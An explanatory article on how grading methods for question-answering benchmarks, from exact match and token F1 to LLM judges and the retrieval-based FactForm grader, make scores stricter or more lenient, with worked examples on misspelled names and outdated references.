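# How grading strictness affects benchmark scores: misspellings, extra text and near-miss answers

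## How a response is marked against a reference answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks for language models consist of questions with short factual or numerical answers, and the people who build them store a reference answer for each question. The model answers in ordinary prose, and a person or program compares its answer with the reference and marks it right or wrong. The published score is usually the percentage marked right.

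Marking a response is easy when it matches the reference answer word for word, but often it doesn't. A response may misspell a name, round a number, leave out half a date, or put the right answer somewhere in a paragraph of explanation. Every benchmark needs a rule for these cases, and stricter grading allows less difference from the reference answer. Two laboratories that use different rules can publish different scores for identical responses.

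### One question, from start to score

SearchQA is a benchmark of trivia clues that a model answers from retrieved text. One clue is about the leader Panamanian courts convicted in 1993, and the reference answer is "Noriega". In an experiment reported in *GRAPHSKILLAA* (Shang, Ge and Guo, 2026), a model answered "Manuel Noriega", and the scoring program marked it wrong.

The *reference answer* is the stored answer, though some benchmarks keep a list of acceptable ones. The *response* is everything the model writes in reply. The *grader* can be a program, a trained classifier, a language model or a person. It compares the response with the reference answer, given the question, and gives a *verdict*, here "incorrect". Reported accuracy is the share of questions with the verdict "correct". Shang and colleagues tested on 200 SearchQA questions, so the verdict on this clue changed the reported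 accuracy by half a percentage point.

Before the comparison, a program often extracts the answer from the response. Shang and colleagues had their models write out their reasoning and then put the answer in a marked block, and graded only that block. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end with the words "Final answer:" and searched for that phrase. Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, did not follow the format on more than 60% of open-form mathematics problems. When the search fails, the model gets no credit even if its answer is correct, so extraction alone can make grading harsh.

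### Exact match, token F1 and containment

The oldest graders in common use compare strings of characters. *Exact match* accepts a response only if it equals a reference answer after some light clean-up. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a large reading-comprehension benchmark, set the practice of ignoring punctuation and articles, which papers still follow a decade later. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) prints the code, which converts both the response and the reference answer to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. It then checks whether the two strings are identical.

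The clean-up still leaves some equivalent answers unmatched. "The F.B.I." and "FBI" both become "fbi", but "Federal Bureau of Investigation", the reference answer in an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), remains a different string. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, cite a question about whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, where the reference is "Napoleon's" and the response "Napoleon" scores zero. Occasionally the clean-up makes different answers match. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of Indonesian questions on clinical nutrition, used the standard English routine, which deletes the "A" from "vitamin A", so "vitamin" and "vitamin A" count as an exact match. Of its 911 reference answers, 67 contain a standalone "a".

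*Token F1* gives credit for overlap. After the same clean-up, the program splits both texts into words (tokens) and counts the words they share, ignoring order. *BOS Summary* (2026) sets out the formulas in their usual form:

- precision P = shared words ÷ words in the response
- recall R = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer
- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that falls closer to the smaller of the two. If a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the best score. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

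*Containment* accepts a response if a reference answer appears anywhere inside it. A plain substring search would find "Iran" inside "Tirana", so *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) treats that search as too permissive and requires the reference to appear as a complete word or phrase. *Not One Belief* (2026) also accepts a response that appears inside the reference.

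The response to the Panamanian clue, "Manuel Noriega", gets a different score under each of three methods, although the reference is "Noriega" in every case. Exact match gives 0 because the two strings differ. For F1, precision is 1/2 because one of the response's two words is in the reference, and recall is 1 because the response includes the reference's only word. F1 is then 2 × 1/2 × 1 ÷ 3/2, or about 0.67. Containment gives 1 because "Noriega" appears in the response.

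If the model had answered "Not Noriega", the scores would still be 0, 0.67 and 1, because none of these rules takes meaning into account. *Not One Belief* describes this as the known weakness of containment and gives the example of a response that says "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the reference answer is Hopper.

Token F1 is also an unreliable measure of how correct an answer is. In an example from Bulian and colleagues, a system was asked for the commonly believed relationship between two classes of computational problem. It answered "P is not equal to NP" where the reference was "NP is not equal to co-NP", and scored 0.84 despite making a different claim. In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) compare two answers that both score 0.5. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" is correct, while "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" is incorrect under their rules, because the question asks when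 Biden took office and dates must be exact.

People do not score especially well under these rules either. The SQuAD team graded one person's answers against other people's, as if a model had produced them. The human score was 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches occurred because one person included a phrase that another left out, as in "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough".

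### Longer responses, and graders that read them

String-matching rules suited systems that copied a few words out of a passage, but chat models answer in sentences. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) notes that paragraph-length answers almost never equal the reference exactly. It instead reports containment, which checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the response, but still calls this exact match, so a metric's name doesn't reliably indicate which rule was used.

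SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, includes a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is "Wout Weghorst". The response "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" is correct. After clean-up it has ten words, two of which match the reference answer, so its F1 is 0.33. The response "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because it adds a player who did not score. It has six words, including the same two matches, so its F1 is 0.5. Exact match rejects both responses, containment accepts both, and token F1 scores the incorrect one higher.

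By 2023 researchers had checked the failures of string matching by hand. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that string matching severely underestimates model accuracy, mostly because models word their answers in different ways. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that it often marks correct answers wrong but rarely marks wrong answers correct. Researchers were still slow to change their methods. Li and colleagues looked at fourteen papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models, and twelve used exact match or F1.

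One replacement is a *trained equivalence classifier*, a fairly small model that has learned from labelled examples whether one answer can stand in for another. Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human ratings to train one. Raters saw a question, its source passage, a reference answer and a candidate, and judged whether the candidate would tell the person asking at least as much as the reference, without dropping anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. A fuller answer may therefore replace a sparse one even when the reverse would lose information. The team then trained BERT, an early language model built for reading text, to predict the ratings.

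Later classifiers vary the method. Li and colleagues base theirs on the rules of trivia competitions. It first predicts the type of question (who, when, where and so on) and which rule applies, then combines those predictions with word-overlap scores to decide whether the response is correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter model on about a million examples that a larger language model had labelled, so the classifier also learns to accept the kinds of errors that the larger model tends to accept.

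The other replacement, now the more common one, is the *LLM judge*, a large language model used as the grader. The researcher gives it instructions, the question, the reference answer and the response, and asks for a label. The judge doesn't need to know the answer itself, because it only compares the response with the reference. Bulian and colleagues argue, of their own classifiers, that this is a much simpler task than answering the question. The prompt in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) has the judge check only whether the response matches the reference in the context of the question, and return 0 or 1. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) also allows 0.5 for partially correct responses. Because the grading rule is written in English, a researcher can make it stricter or more lenient by rewording the instructions.

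Judges cost more to run than string rules, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues add that the result depends on which judge and prompt the researcher picks. Some researchers therefore combine methods. For its search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) runs exact match first and calls a judge only when exact match fails. Adding the judge can therefore only raise scores, because it never reviews a response that exact match has accepted. Some published scores still rest on string rules alone. Shang and colleagues' 2026 experiments use exact match for SearchQA, as the Noriega verdict shows, and *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports exact match, F1 and containment but omits its judge's scores. That judge had marked between 11% and 65% of abstentions as correct, depending on the system under test.

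### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

An abstention fits badly into a scheme with two verdicts. "I don't know" is not a correct answer to the World Cup question, but neither is it a false claim about who scored. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, gave their LLM judge three labels:

- *correct*: the response fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it
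- *incorrect*: the response contradicts the reference answer in any way, even tentatively
- *not attempted*: the response does not fully give the reference answer, and nothing in it contradicts that answer

The judge's instructions go on to settle particular cases, misspelled names and rounded numbers among them.

Let *c*, *i* and *n* be the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted responses. SimpleQA reports two rates. *Overall correct* is c ÷ (c + i + n), the share of all questions that the model got right. *Correct given attempted* is c ÷ (c + i), the share of attempted questions that it got right. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n). Token F1 is also a harmonic mean, but it compares the words of two answers, while the F-score summarises a whole test.

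Labelling declined questions separately narrows the gap between two models in the 2024 results. GPT-4o got 38.2% of all questions right and declined 1.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and declined 35.0%. They are more than nine points apart on overall correct, but their F-scores are closer, at 38.4 for GPT-4o and 35.0 for Claude, because Claude was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted and GPT-4o on 38.0%.

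A grader can therefore change the F-score without changing which responses it marks correct. If a harsher grader had marked 10% of all Claude's responses as incorrect instead of not attempted, overall correct would have stayed at 28.9%, but the F-score would have dropped from 35.0 to 33.0.

The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues prove that a model gains on average by answering whenever it has a better than even chance of being right, but their formula sets a lower threshold. An attempt adds 2 to the denominator, an abstention adds 1, and a correct answer adds 2 to the numerator, so a guess raises the expected score once its chance of being right exceeds roughly half the model's current F-score. For a model with an F-score of 35%, that threshold is just over one in six. Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct response, 0 for not attempting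 and −*p* for an incorrect one. With *p* set to 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero. They concede that the value of *p* is somewhat arbitrary.

### Strict errors, lenient errors and strictness

Graders make two kinds of errors. A *strict error* is a correct answer marked incorrect, such as "Manuel Noriega". A *lenient error* is an incorrect answer marked correct, such as "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" under containment.

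Two rates describe a grader's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct answers that the grader marks correct, and strict errors lower it. *Specificity* is the share of truly incorrect answers that the grader marks incorrect, and lenient errors lower it. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case of a judge that calls every answer correct, which has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity and gives every model a score of 100%.

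Judging whether an answer is "truly correct" requires a standard independent of the grader. Lee and colleagues use human judgment, and assume that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. This assumption matters a lot for borderline answers. For example, if the reference answer is "Jan 20, 2021", whether "2021" deserves credit depends on how much detail the question required, and until someone decides that, there is no fact about which grader is wrong.

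A grader's *strictness* is determined by which differences from the reference answer it accepts. Exact match ignores only differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. Containment accepts any amount of added text, but the response must include the reference answer letter for letter. A grader can therefore be strict about one kind of difference and lenient about another, so a single ranking from strict to lenient will sometimes mislead.

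A grader's strictness is also distinct from its accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 responses are correct. Grader A rejects 6 of the correct responses and makes no other mistakes. Grader B accepts all the correct responses and 6 of the 40 incorrect ones. Both graders judge 94 responses correctly, but the model scores 54% under Grader A and 66% under Grader B.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors | Reported accuracy |
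|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 90% | 100% | 6 strict | 54% |
| Grader B | 100% | 85% | 6 lenient | 66% |

Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite kinds of mistakes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had judges built on ten models mark the same 600 responses to very hard exam questions, and all the judges had broadly similar accuracy. On the items where nearly all of them agreed, GPT-5.5's mistakes were all strict and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all lenient. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are lenient. This measures the direction of the mistakes but not their number, so a judge whose only error was lenient would score 100%.

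A judge can also be inconsistent. When *Causal Memory Policy* had its judge mark the same 50 outputs twenty times, the accuracy ranged from 30% to 38%. Such a judge applies no fixed standard, so calling it strict or lenient describes only its average.

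## When two differently worded answers count as the same

A grader that does more than compare strings needs a standard for which wordings are interchangeable. Bulian and colleagues had raters judge *answer equivalence*. By this standard, a response can replace the reference if it omits no relevant information and adds nothing misleading or superfluous.

Whether two answers count as the same can depend on which one is the reference. One SQuAD question asks for an acquired condition that causes immunodeficiency, and the reference is "HIV/AIDS". Raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", which adds a second cause. If the longer answer were the reference, the shorter one would fail because it omits a cause. A response also gets full credit if it improves on the reference by leaving out something irrelevant or misleading.

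Exact match and token F1 give the same score if the reference and the answer are swapped, so they can't distinguish added words from omitted ones. Another SQuAD question asks what is typical of Southern California's weather besides sunny days. The reference is "infrequent rain", and the answer "rain" gets a token F1 of 0.67 although it omits the important word, "infrequent". The score would also be 0.67 if "rain" were the reference and "infrequent rain" the answer. Which text is the reference also matters for trained classifiers. Bulian and colleagues' classifier, BEM, agreed with raters on 89.7% of test cases, compared with 84.6% for a symmetric version.

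Equivalence also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question asks what types of teachers are retiring, but not if it asks about schools. Occasionally it depends on the passage too. When a question asks who Tesla predicted would run the world, "Queen Bees" can replace "women" only because the passage uses the phrase as a metaphor. Bulian and colleagues checked 100 examples and estimate that 2–3% of cases need a close look at the passage.

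Raters first ruled out completely different answers and then judged the rest for equivalence. If a response failed, they also recorded whether it removed important information and whether it added something misleading or excessive. In an earlier, shorter version of the question, the team asked only whether one answer could be used in place of the other. This confused raters, so the team added the criteria to the question.

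Raters judged 55% of the answer pairs that did not match exactly to be equivalent. Where several people rated the same pair, they all agreed more than 88% of the time. Counting equivalent answers as correct raised the accuracy of three systems by 7 to 12 percentage points over exact match, with the weakest rising from 71.6% to 83.3%. These were older systems that copied short phrases from a passage, whereas a chat model writes sentences, which have more room for additions and omissions.

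### Rules from quiz competitions

Raters must use their own judgment to apply words such as "misleading" and "superfluous". Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, looked for firmer rules in trivia competitions, where players protest rulings they think unfair. They drew on the guidelines of National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT), an American company that supplies quiz competitions, as well as the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and a 2020 contest for question-answering systems. They discarded rules that apply only to spoken answers and arrived at a set of seven. *PEDANTS*, a later paper by Li and colleagues, keeps the same seven rules. The examples below come from *CFMatch*.

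| Rule | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Widely known aliases are acceptable | "Katherine Maria Mulgrew" for "Kate Mulgrew" | "Department of Mobile Vehicles" for "DMV" |
| 2. Dates and numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation | "1945" for "Sep 2, 1945", when the question asks for the year | "18 feet" for "16–20 feet" |
| 3. Less detail is acceptable if the essential part remains | "Alexander Fleming" for "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming" | "The Late Show" for "The Late Late Show with James Corden" |
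| 4. More detail is acceptable if it does not contradict the question or reference | "August 3, 2009" for "2009" | "beetle and formicidae" for "beetle" |
| 5. Meaning decides, however many words overlap | "solar energy from sun" for "solar radiation from sun" | "group B" for "group A" |
| 6. Irrelevant or inaccurate answers are incorrect | (none) | "formation of the Premier League" for "first Super Bowl" |
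| 7. A correct answer missing from the reference list is acceptable | "2022" for "2015, 2017", as a year the Golden State Warriors won the NBA championship | (none) |

Many of the correct answers that exact match rejects contain added information. In the *CFMatch* study, two annotators applied the rules to 250 responses. About 90% were correct answers that exact match had rejected, and 52.4% were correct under rule 4, which covers added detail. For example, one question asks which role an actress played in *A Patch of Blue*. The reference is "Selina D'Arcy", and the response was "Elizabeth Hartman played the role of Selina D'Arcy". Li and colleagues had picked responses on which two versions of a trained classifier disagreed, so the percentages describe difficult cases and are not error rates for a whole benchmark.

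Applying the rules still takes judgment. In *PEDANTS*, Li and colleagues reject "a rock" where the reference is "a boulder", because a rock can be any size. They accept "endoscope" for "laparoscope", following a *Jeopardy!* ruling, because an endoscope is a broader class of instrument for looking inside the body. Yet both responses name a broader category than the reference, and both fit the question. Paid annotators using these rules reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. Bulian and colleagues' raters reached 0.84 on simpler material.

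Quiz competitions have ways of settling such cases that most benchmarks lack. NAQT's *Correctness Guidelines* (2025) distinguishes accuracy from precision. "Harrison" is accurate but imprecise for William Henry Harrison, so the moderator would usually ask the player for more. Question writers underline the words an answer must include and list alternatives, with "or" before a fully equivalent one and "accept" before one that is acceptable only because of how the question is worded. A benchmark usually stores just the reference and collects one response, so the grader has to infer which part of the reference is essential and can't ask for more.

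### Matching the reference, being true and satisfying a reader

Rule 7 requires something that the others mostly do not. To accept "2022" for the Warriors, a grader must know that they won that year, and neither the question nor the reference contains that fact. Graders often run together three questions:

- Does the response match the reference?
- Is the response true?
- Would the response satisfy the person who asked?

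An answer can match the reference, be true, or satisfy the person asking without doing all three. TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, asks for the largest city in Ohio and wrongly gives Cleveland as the reference. The true answer, "Columbus", would satisfy someone who wanted to know, but it doesn't match. If a question asks where the Eiffel Tower is and the reference is "France", the answer "Europe" is true but doesn't match, and it would probably disappoint the person asking.

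*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses separate rubrics for truth and consistency. Under the truth rubric, an LLM judge rates how truthful a response is without seeing a reference. Under the consistency rubric, it rates how consistent the response is with a reference that the instructions describe as correct. "Columbus", which is true but conflicts with the reference, should get a high rating for truth and a low one for consistency. The truth rubric, however, is only as reliable as the judge's knowledge of the subject.

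According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), an ideal judge bases its verdict on the reference it receives. There is a good case for this, because a judge that overruled references from memory would favour models that share its mistakes. But it also means that correct answers are marked wrong if the reference list omits them. Bulian and colleagues' raters considered what a response would convey to the person asking, but they too measured it against the reference. Their paper states that this approach rewards only answers equivalent to a listed one, whereas human graders at the 2020 contest also credited correct answers missing from the list.

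TREC's *Judging Guidelines*, written for an early large evaluation of question-answering systems, followed an older convention of judging answers against their source document. A system got credit for an answer taken from a document even if the document was wrong, and "Who is President of the United States?" was to be judged in the document's context. This is a sensible way to test whether a system can find and read an answer, but it suits a chat model less well when the model answers from memory and the user wants to know who is president now.

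### Incomplete and outdated references

A grader can follow its references perfectly and still reject true answers. *Let the Agent Search* (2026) gives an extreme case from Timeline-CronQuestion, a benchmark built from a database of dated facts. Some questions have several valid answers in the database, but the benchmark stores only one. Of the tested system's 406 responses to simple questions that exact match marked wrong, 371 (91.4%) were factually correct. On medium-difficulty questions, incomplete references accounted for 23% of errors. The benchmark's builders probably generated questions from a sample of the facts and overlooked others that fitted equally well. The researchers rechecked their own system's errors and had an interest in finding correct answers, but the answers can be checked independently against the database.

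References also go out of date. SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark, gives China as the world's most populous country, but by 2025 it was India. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the questions whose answers change over time from five well-known benchmarks and searched the web for the current answers. As of July 2025, 24% to 64% of the references for these questions were outdated, depending on the benchmark. They then tested eight models and counted how often a model gave the current answer but disagreed with the reference. This happened on 7.6% to 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions.

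These rates are approximate. Annotators who checked a sample of the search results judged 89.5% of the retrieved answers accurate, so search errors may have made some references look outdated. GPT-4o-mini extracted many of the current answers and was also one of the models tested, which may have raised its own rate. That rate was the highest on four of the five benchmarks. The 64% figure comes from BoolQ, which supplies a passage with each yes-or-no question. If the task is to answer from the passage, an old answer may still be the right one, as under TREC's convention.

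### The FactForm study

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared graders against human judgments of factual truth. They also built a grader of their own, FactForm, which accepts a response that matches a reference and otherwise looks for evidence. It works in three steps:

1. A language model sees only the question. It writes up to three Wikipedia searches, and a second call summarises the results in a short note. Because the model has not seen the response, it can't search for evidence to fit it.
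2. An LLM judge fills in a fixed form. It records whether the response commits to one answer and how that answer compares with the references. If the answer doesn't match, the judge records whether the note supports or contradicts it. If the answer is different from every reference and the note doesn't settle the matter, the judge uses its own knowledge. It also checks for false statements about the thing asked.
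3. A program converts the form into a score from 0 to 1. A reference match or a supporting note gives 1, and a contradicting note gives 0. A false statement about the thing asked cuts the form's score to a quarter. The form supplies 90% of the final score, and the judge's overall estimate that the response is correct supplies the other 10%.

Feng and colleagues finalized the method and then tested it on 998 responses not used in development. The responses came from five systems in the dataset behind *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, and the dataset's own labels mark about half of them correct. Human annotators labelled 400 of the responses: all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three reference-only LLM judges, and 233 drawn at random from the rest. The researchers then weighted the results to represent all 998.

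Two annotators labelled each response independently. They saw the question and response but not the reference, and looked up the facts themselves. A third person settled the 44 disagreements. The final labels were 272 correct, 112 incorrect and 16 that were either abstentions or impossible to determine. By the weighted estimate, about 30% of the responses that the dataset marks incorrect were factually correct, and about 4% of those it marks correct were factually wrong.

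In the table below, lenient error is the average score a grader gave to incorrect responses, and strict error is 1 minus its average score for correct responses. For a grader that gives only 0 or 1, lenient error is the share of incorrect responses it accepted, and strict error is the share of correct responses it rejected. Balanced error is the average of the two.

| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error |
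|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | .010 | .821 | .416 |
| Token F1 | .069 | .666 | .368 |
| Containment | .058 | .284 | .171 |
| BEM | .395 | .153 | .274 |
| PEDANTS | .318 | .164 | .241 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | .071 | .161 | .116 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | .062 | .169 | .116 |
| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | .027 | .198 | .112 |
| FactForm | .073 | .082 | .077 |

Exact match rejected about four in five correct responses because it fails any response with added words. In an earlier pilot, Feng and colleagues told models to give only a concise answer, and exact match rejected 42% of the correct responses. The difference in response style probably explains much of the gap between the two rates. Containment accepts any response that includes the reference answer, even with added words. This avoids most of these errors, but containment still rejects paraphrases and accepts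 some wrong responses.

BEM and PEDANTS err mainly by accepting wrong answers. BEM was trained on short phrases copied from passages, and Bulian and colleagues warned that it generally accepts more specific answers, even when the added detail may be invented. It also confuses words with related meanings. In the *CFMatch* study, its judgments differed from human ones on 702 of 1,688 responses from an unfamiliar benchmark, and it accepted "more" for "less" and "Wednesday" for "Thursday". PEDANTS still relies partly on word overlap, and its limited vocabulary and lack of world knowledge probably make it hard for it to detect a wrong fact in a fluent sentence that shares words with the correct answer.

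The LLM judges made few lenient errors because they compared each response closely with the references, but they also rejected correct answers that the references lacked. During development, Feng and colleagues found 26 responses that the dataset's labels rejected but people judged correct. Judges with only the references gave these responses average scores between .29 and .34, compared with .65 to .78 from judges that also had retrieved facts. In the main test, the dataset's labels had rejected about 22% of the correct responses, which is close to the correct-or-incorrect judge's strict error of .198. The strict error would be smaller on a benchmark where most correct responses match a reference.

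Some of these strict errors involve precision as well as missing facts. One question asks where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, and the reference answer is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. The correct-or-incorrect judge rejected "Melbourne", while FactForm and the human annotators accepted it. A quizmaster might well have asked for a more specific answer. The annotators' standard is therefore more lenient about detail than some benchmark designers would choose, and a grader that requires the reference's level of detail is counted as making a strict error.

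FactForm's gain comes almost entirely from rejecting incorrect answers. On responses that the dataset marks incorrect, its error was .156, compared with .316 to .346 for the reference-only judges. On responses marked correct, FactForm was less accurate than the correct-or-incorrect judge, with a balanced error of .244 against .192. FactForm accepted "Columbus" because its note supported that answer. The same procedure also accepted "9" as the Beaufort number for a gale, where the reference was 8, because a loosely worded note described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9.

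Retrieved evidence accounts for only part of the improvement. Without the note, FactForm's balanced error rose from .077 to .087, still below that of the best reference-only judge, so much of the improvement came from the form and the judge's own knowledge. The advantage also depends on the model that fills in the form. The main results used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra as judge, FactForm's balanced error was .071 on the labelled responses that every grader scored, compared with about .05 for the reference-only judges, a difference small enough to be due to chance. FactForm cost about four times as much per response as an ordinary judge ($0.0034 against $0.0008). If the references are complete and current, a plain comparison with them may be better.

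### How exact match reversed a choice between confidence rules

Errors from strict grading can also distort decisions that rely on the grades. Some systems state a probability that each answer is correct and give the answer only if that probability passes a threshold. A developer may use the stated probability as it is, adjust it with a curve fitted to earlier graded answers, or assign every answer the same probability. Developers usually choose among these *confidence rules* by Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), where lower is better.

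In their pilot, Feng and colleagues had two models answer 300 questions from three benchmarks. They used exact-match labels to fit the adjustments and pick a rule for each model and benchmark, then tested the chosen rules on held-back answers. People judged 141 of these answers correct or incorrect. With exact-match labels, the chosen rules scored 0.239 better than the stated probabilities. With human labels on the same answers and probabilities, they scored 0.103 worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166).

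Some algebra explains the reversal. Suppose rule *a* gives an answer probability *p*ₐ and rule *b* gives it *p*_b. Let *s* be the grader's label and *Y* the human label. The grader's comparison of the two rules on this answer is (*p*ₐ − *s*)² − (*p*_b − *s*)², and the human comparison has *Y* in place of *s*. Subtracting the human comparison from the grader's leaves

−2(*p*ₐ − *p*_b)(*s* − *Y*)

A grading error affects the comparison only when the two rules assign different probabilities, and its effect grows with the difference. For one correct answer that exact match rejected, an adjusted rule gave 0.72 and the model's stated probability was 1.00. Here *s* − *Y* is −1, so the error moves the comparison by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, in favour of the adjusted rule. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 incorrect ones, so all its errors favoured whichever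 rule gave the correct answer a lower probability.

The chosen rules would have made the systems too cautious. At a threshold of 0.8, they let through 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than the stated probabilities did and blocked only 7.8 more wrong ones.

The effect was smaller on 255 new questions. The chosen rule was ahead by 0.121 under exact match and behind by 0.017 under human labels, though the interval for that deficit, −0.031 to 0.060, includes zero. On the 998 responses from the main study, Feng and colleagues had another model supply the probabilities. Selecting by exact match or token F1 gave clearly worse rules than selecting by human labels, and selecting by FactForm gave a rule slightly worse than the best. The algebra shows the direction in which errors from strict grading shift the choice of rule, but the evidence that they reverse it comes mainly from the 141 pilot answers.

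## Misspelled, incomplete and wrong names

A response can get several letters of a name wrong and still identify the right person, or get one letter wrong and identify someone else. A grader that reads for meaning therefore has to decide which variants of a name refer to the same person or place. This matters for many benchmarks because names are common answers. When Wei and colleagues had a language model sort SimpleQA's reference answers by type, 24.1% were people and 9.9% were places.

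### Five kinds of name error

SimpleQA's grading instructions use the name of one of the paper's own authors, Hyung Won Chung, to illustrate misspelling. Variants of his name and a few others show five kinds of error:

- A *typing error* changes a letter or two by accident, as in "Hyun Won Chung".
- An *alternative transliteration* is another accepted way of writing a name from a different script. Korean given names appear in English as one word or two, so "Hyungwon Chung" may not be a mistake at all. English-language sources write the name of Libya's former leader as both "Gaddafi" and "Qadhafi".
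- A *partial name* leaves something out, as in "Michelle" for Michelle Obama.
- A *garbled name* has several wrong letters but still points to only one person, as in "Hyoong Won Choong".
- A *wrong name* is the correctly spelled name of someone or something else, as in "Iraq" for "Iran", or "George W. Bush" for his father, "George H. W. Bush".

A wrong name identifies the wrong person or thing. The other four kinds of error concern how the response writes the name or how much of it the response gives. The text alone doesn't always show which kind of error a response contains. For example, "Hyun Won Chung" could be a typing error or a different person, because "Hyun" is also a Korean name.

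One obvious automatic test is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Changing "Hyung" to "Hyoong" takes two edits, replacing "u" with "o" and inserting a second "o". Changing "Chung" to "Choong" takes two more, for a total of four. "Austria" becomes "Australia" with two insertions, and "Iran" becomes "Iraq" with one substitution. The table gives edit distance and token F1 for several pairs, after lower-casing and removing punctuation.

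| Reference | Response | Edits | Token F1 | Same person or place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyung Won Chung | Hyun Won Chung | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Hyung Won Chung | Hyungwon Chung | 1 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Hyung Won Chung | Hyoong Won Choong | 4 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Michelle Obama | Michelle | 6 | 0.67 | Yes, if the question is about Barack Obama's wife |
| Iran | Iraq | 1 | 0 | No |
| Austria | Australia | 2 | 0 | No |
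| George H. W. Bush | George W. Bush | 2 | 0.86 | No |

No cut-off on edit distance separates the right answers from the wrong ones. A program that allows four edits accepts "Hyoong Won Choong" but also all three wrong names. A program that allows only one edit rejects "Hyoong Won Choong" and still accepts "Iraq". Dividing the number of edits by the length of the longer string doesn't help either, as it gives 0.24 for "Hyoong Won Choong", 0.22 for "Australia" and 0.25 for "Iraq". Token F1 gives its highest score in the table to the wrong President Bush, whose name contains three of the four words in his father's name.

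A better test is whether the name in the response belongs to someone or something else that could plausibly answer the question. If a question asks which country had an Islamic revolution in 1979, a model that answers "Iraq" has almost certainly named the wrong country rather than misspelled "Iran". "Hyoong Won Choong" isn't the name of another plausible answer, which suggests a misspelling. This test requires knowledge of the world, so it can't be done with a formula that only compares two strings.

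### Rules for misspelled and partial names

Wei and colleagues tell their LLM judge not to penalise typos in a person's name if it is "clearly the same name". They list "Hyoong Won Choong", "Hyungwon Chung" and "Hyun Won Chung" as answers to mark correct, and leave other cases to the judge.

The rule applies only to people's names. A more general instruction requires the judge to ignore capitals, punctuation, grammar and word order, but it doesn't cover spelling, so the judge decides how to treat a misspelled town or company. There is some reason to be more careful with these other names. One SimpleQA reference answer is "KVOS-TV", a television station in Washington state, and changing the S to an A gives KVOA, a station in Arizona.

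A separate instruction allows a response to leave out information that the question makes obvious, so "Michelle" is correct when the question asks for the name of Barack Obama's wife.

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) set a stricter rule for partial names in *FreshLLMs*, requiring a complete name or a commonly recognised one. They graded the responses themselves on their benchmark, FreshQA, which has 600 questions, many of them about facts that change over time. In one of their worked examples, the response "100% of people said Jeff" to a question asking who founded Amazon gets no credit in either of FreshQA's two grading modes.

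The two benchmarks disagree less than these examples suggest. The SimpleQA question contains the name "Obama", whereas "Who founded Amazon?" doesn't contain "Bezos", so SimpleQA's judge probably wouldn't mark "Jeff" correct either. The benchmarks would disagree more clearly over "Michelle", which SimpleQA accepts. It is an incomplete name, and few people would recognise it as Michelle Obama's without the question.

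The benchmarks also differ in how they handle alternative names. Vu and colleagues collected additional valid answers by hand, including different names for the same person. Such a list makes grading predictable, but it can't include every possible misspelling. SimpleQA's instruction covers unforeseen misspellings, but it relies on the judge.

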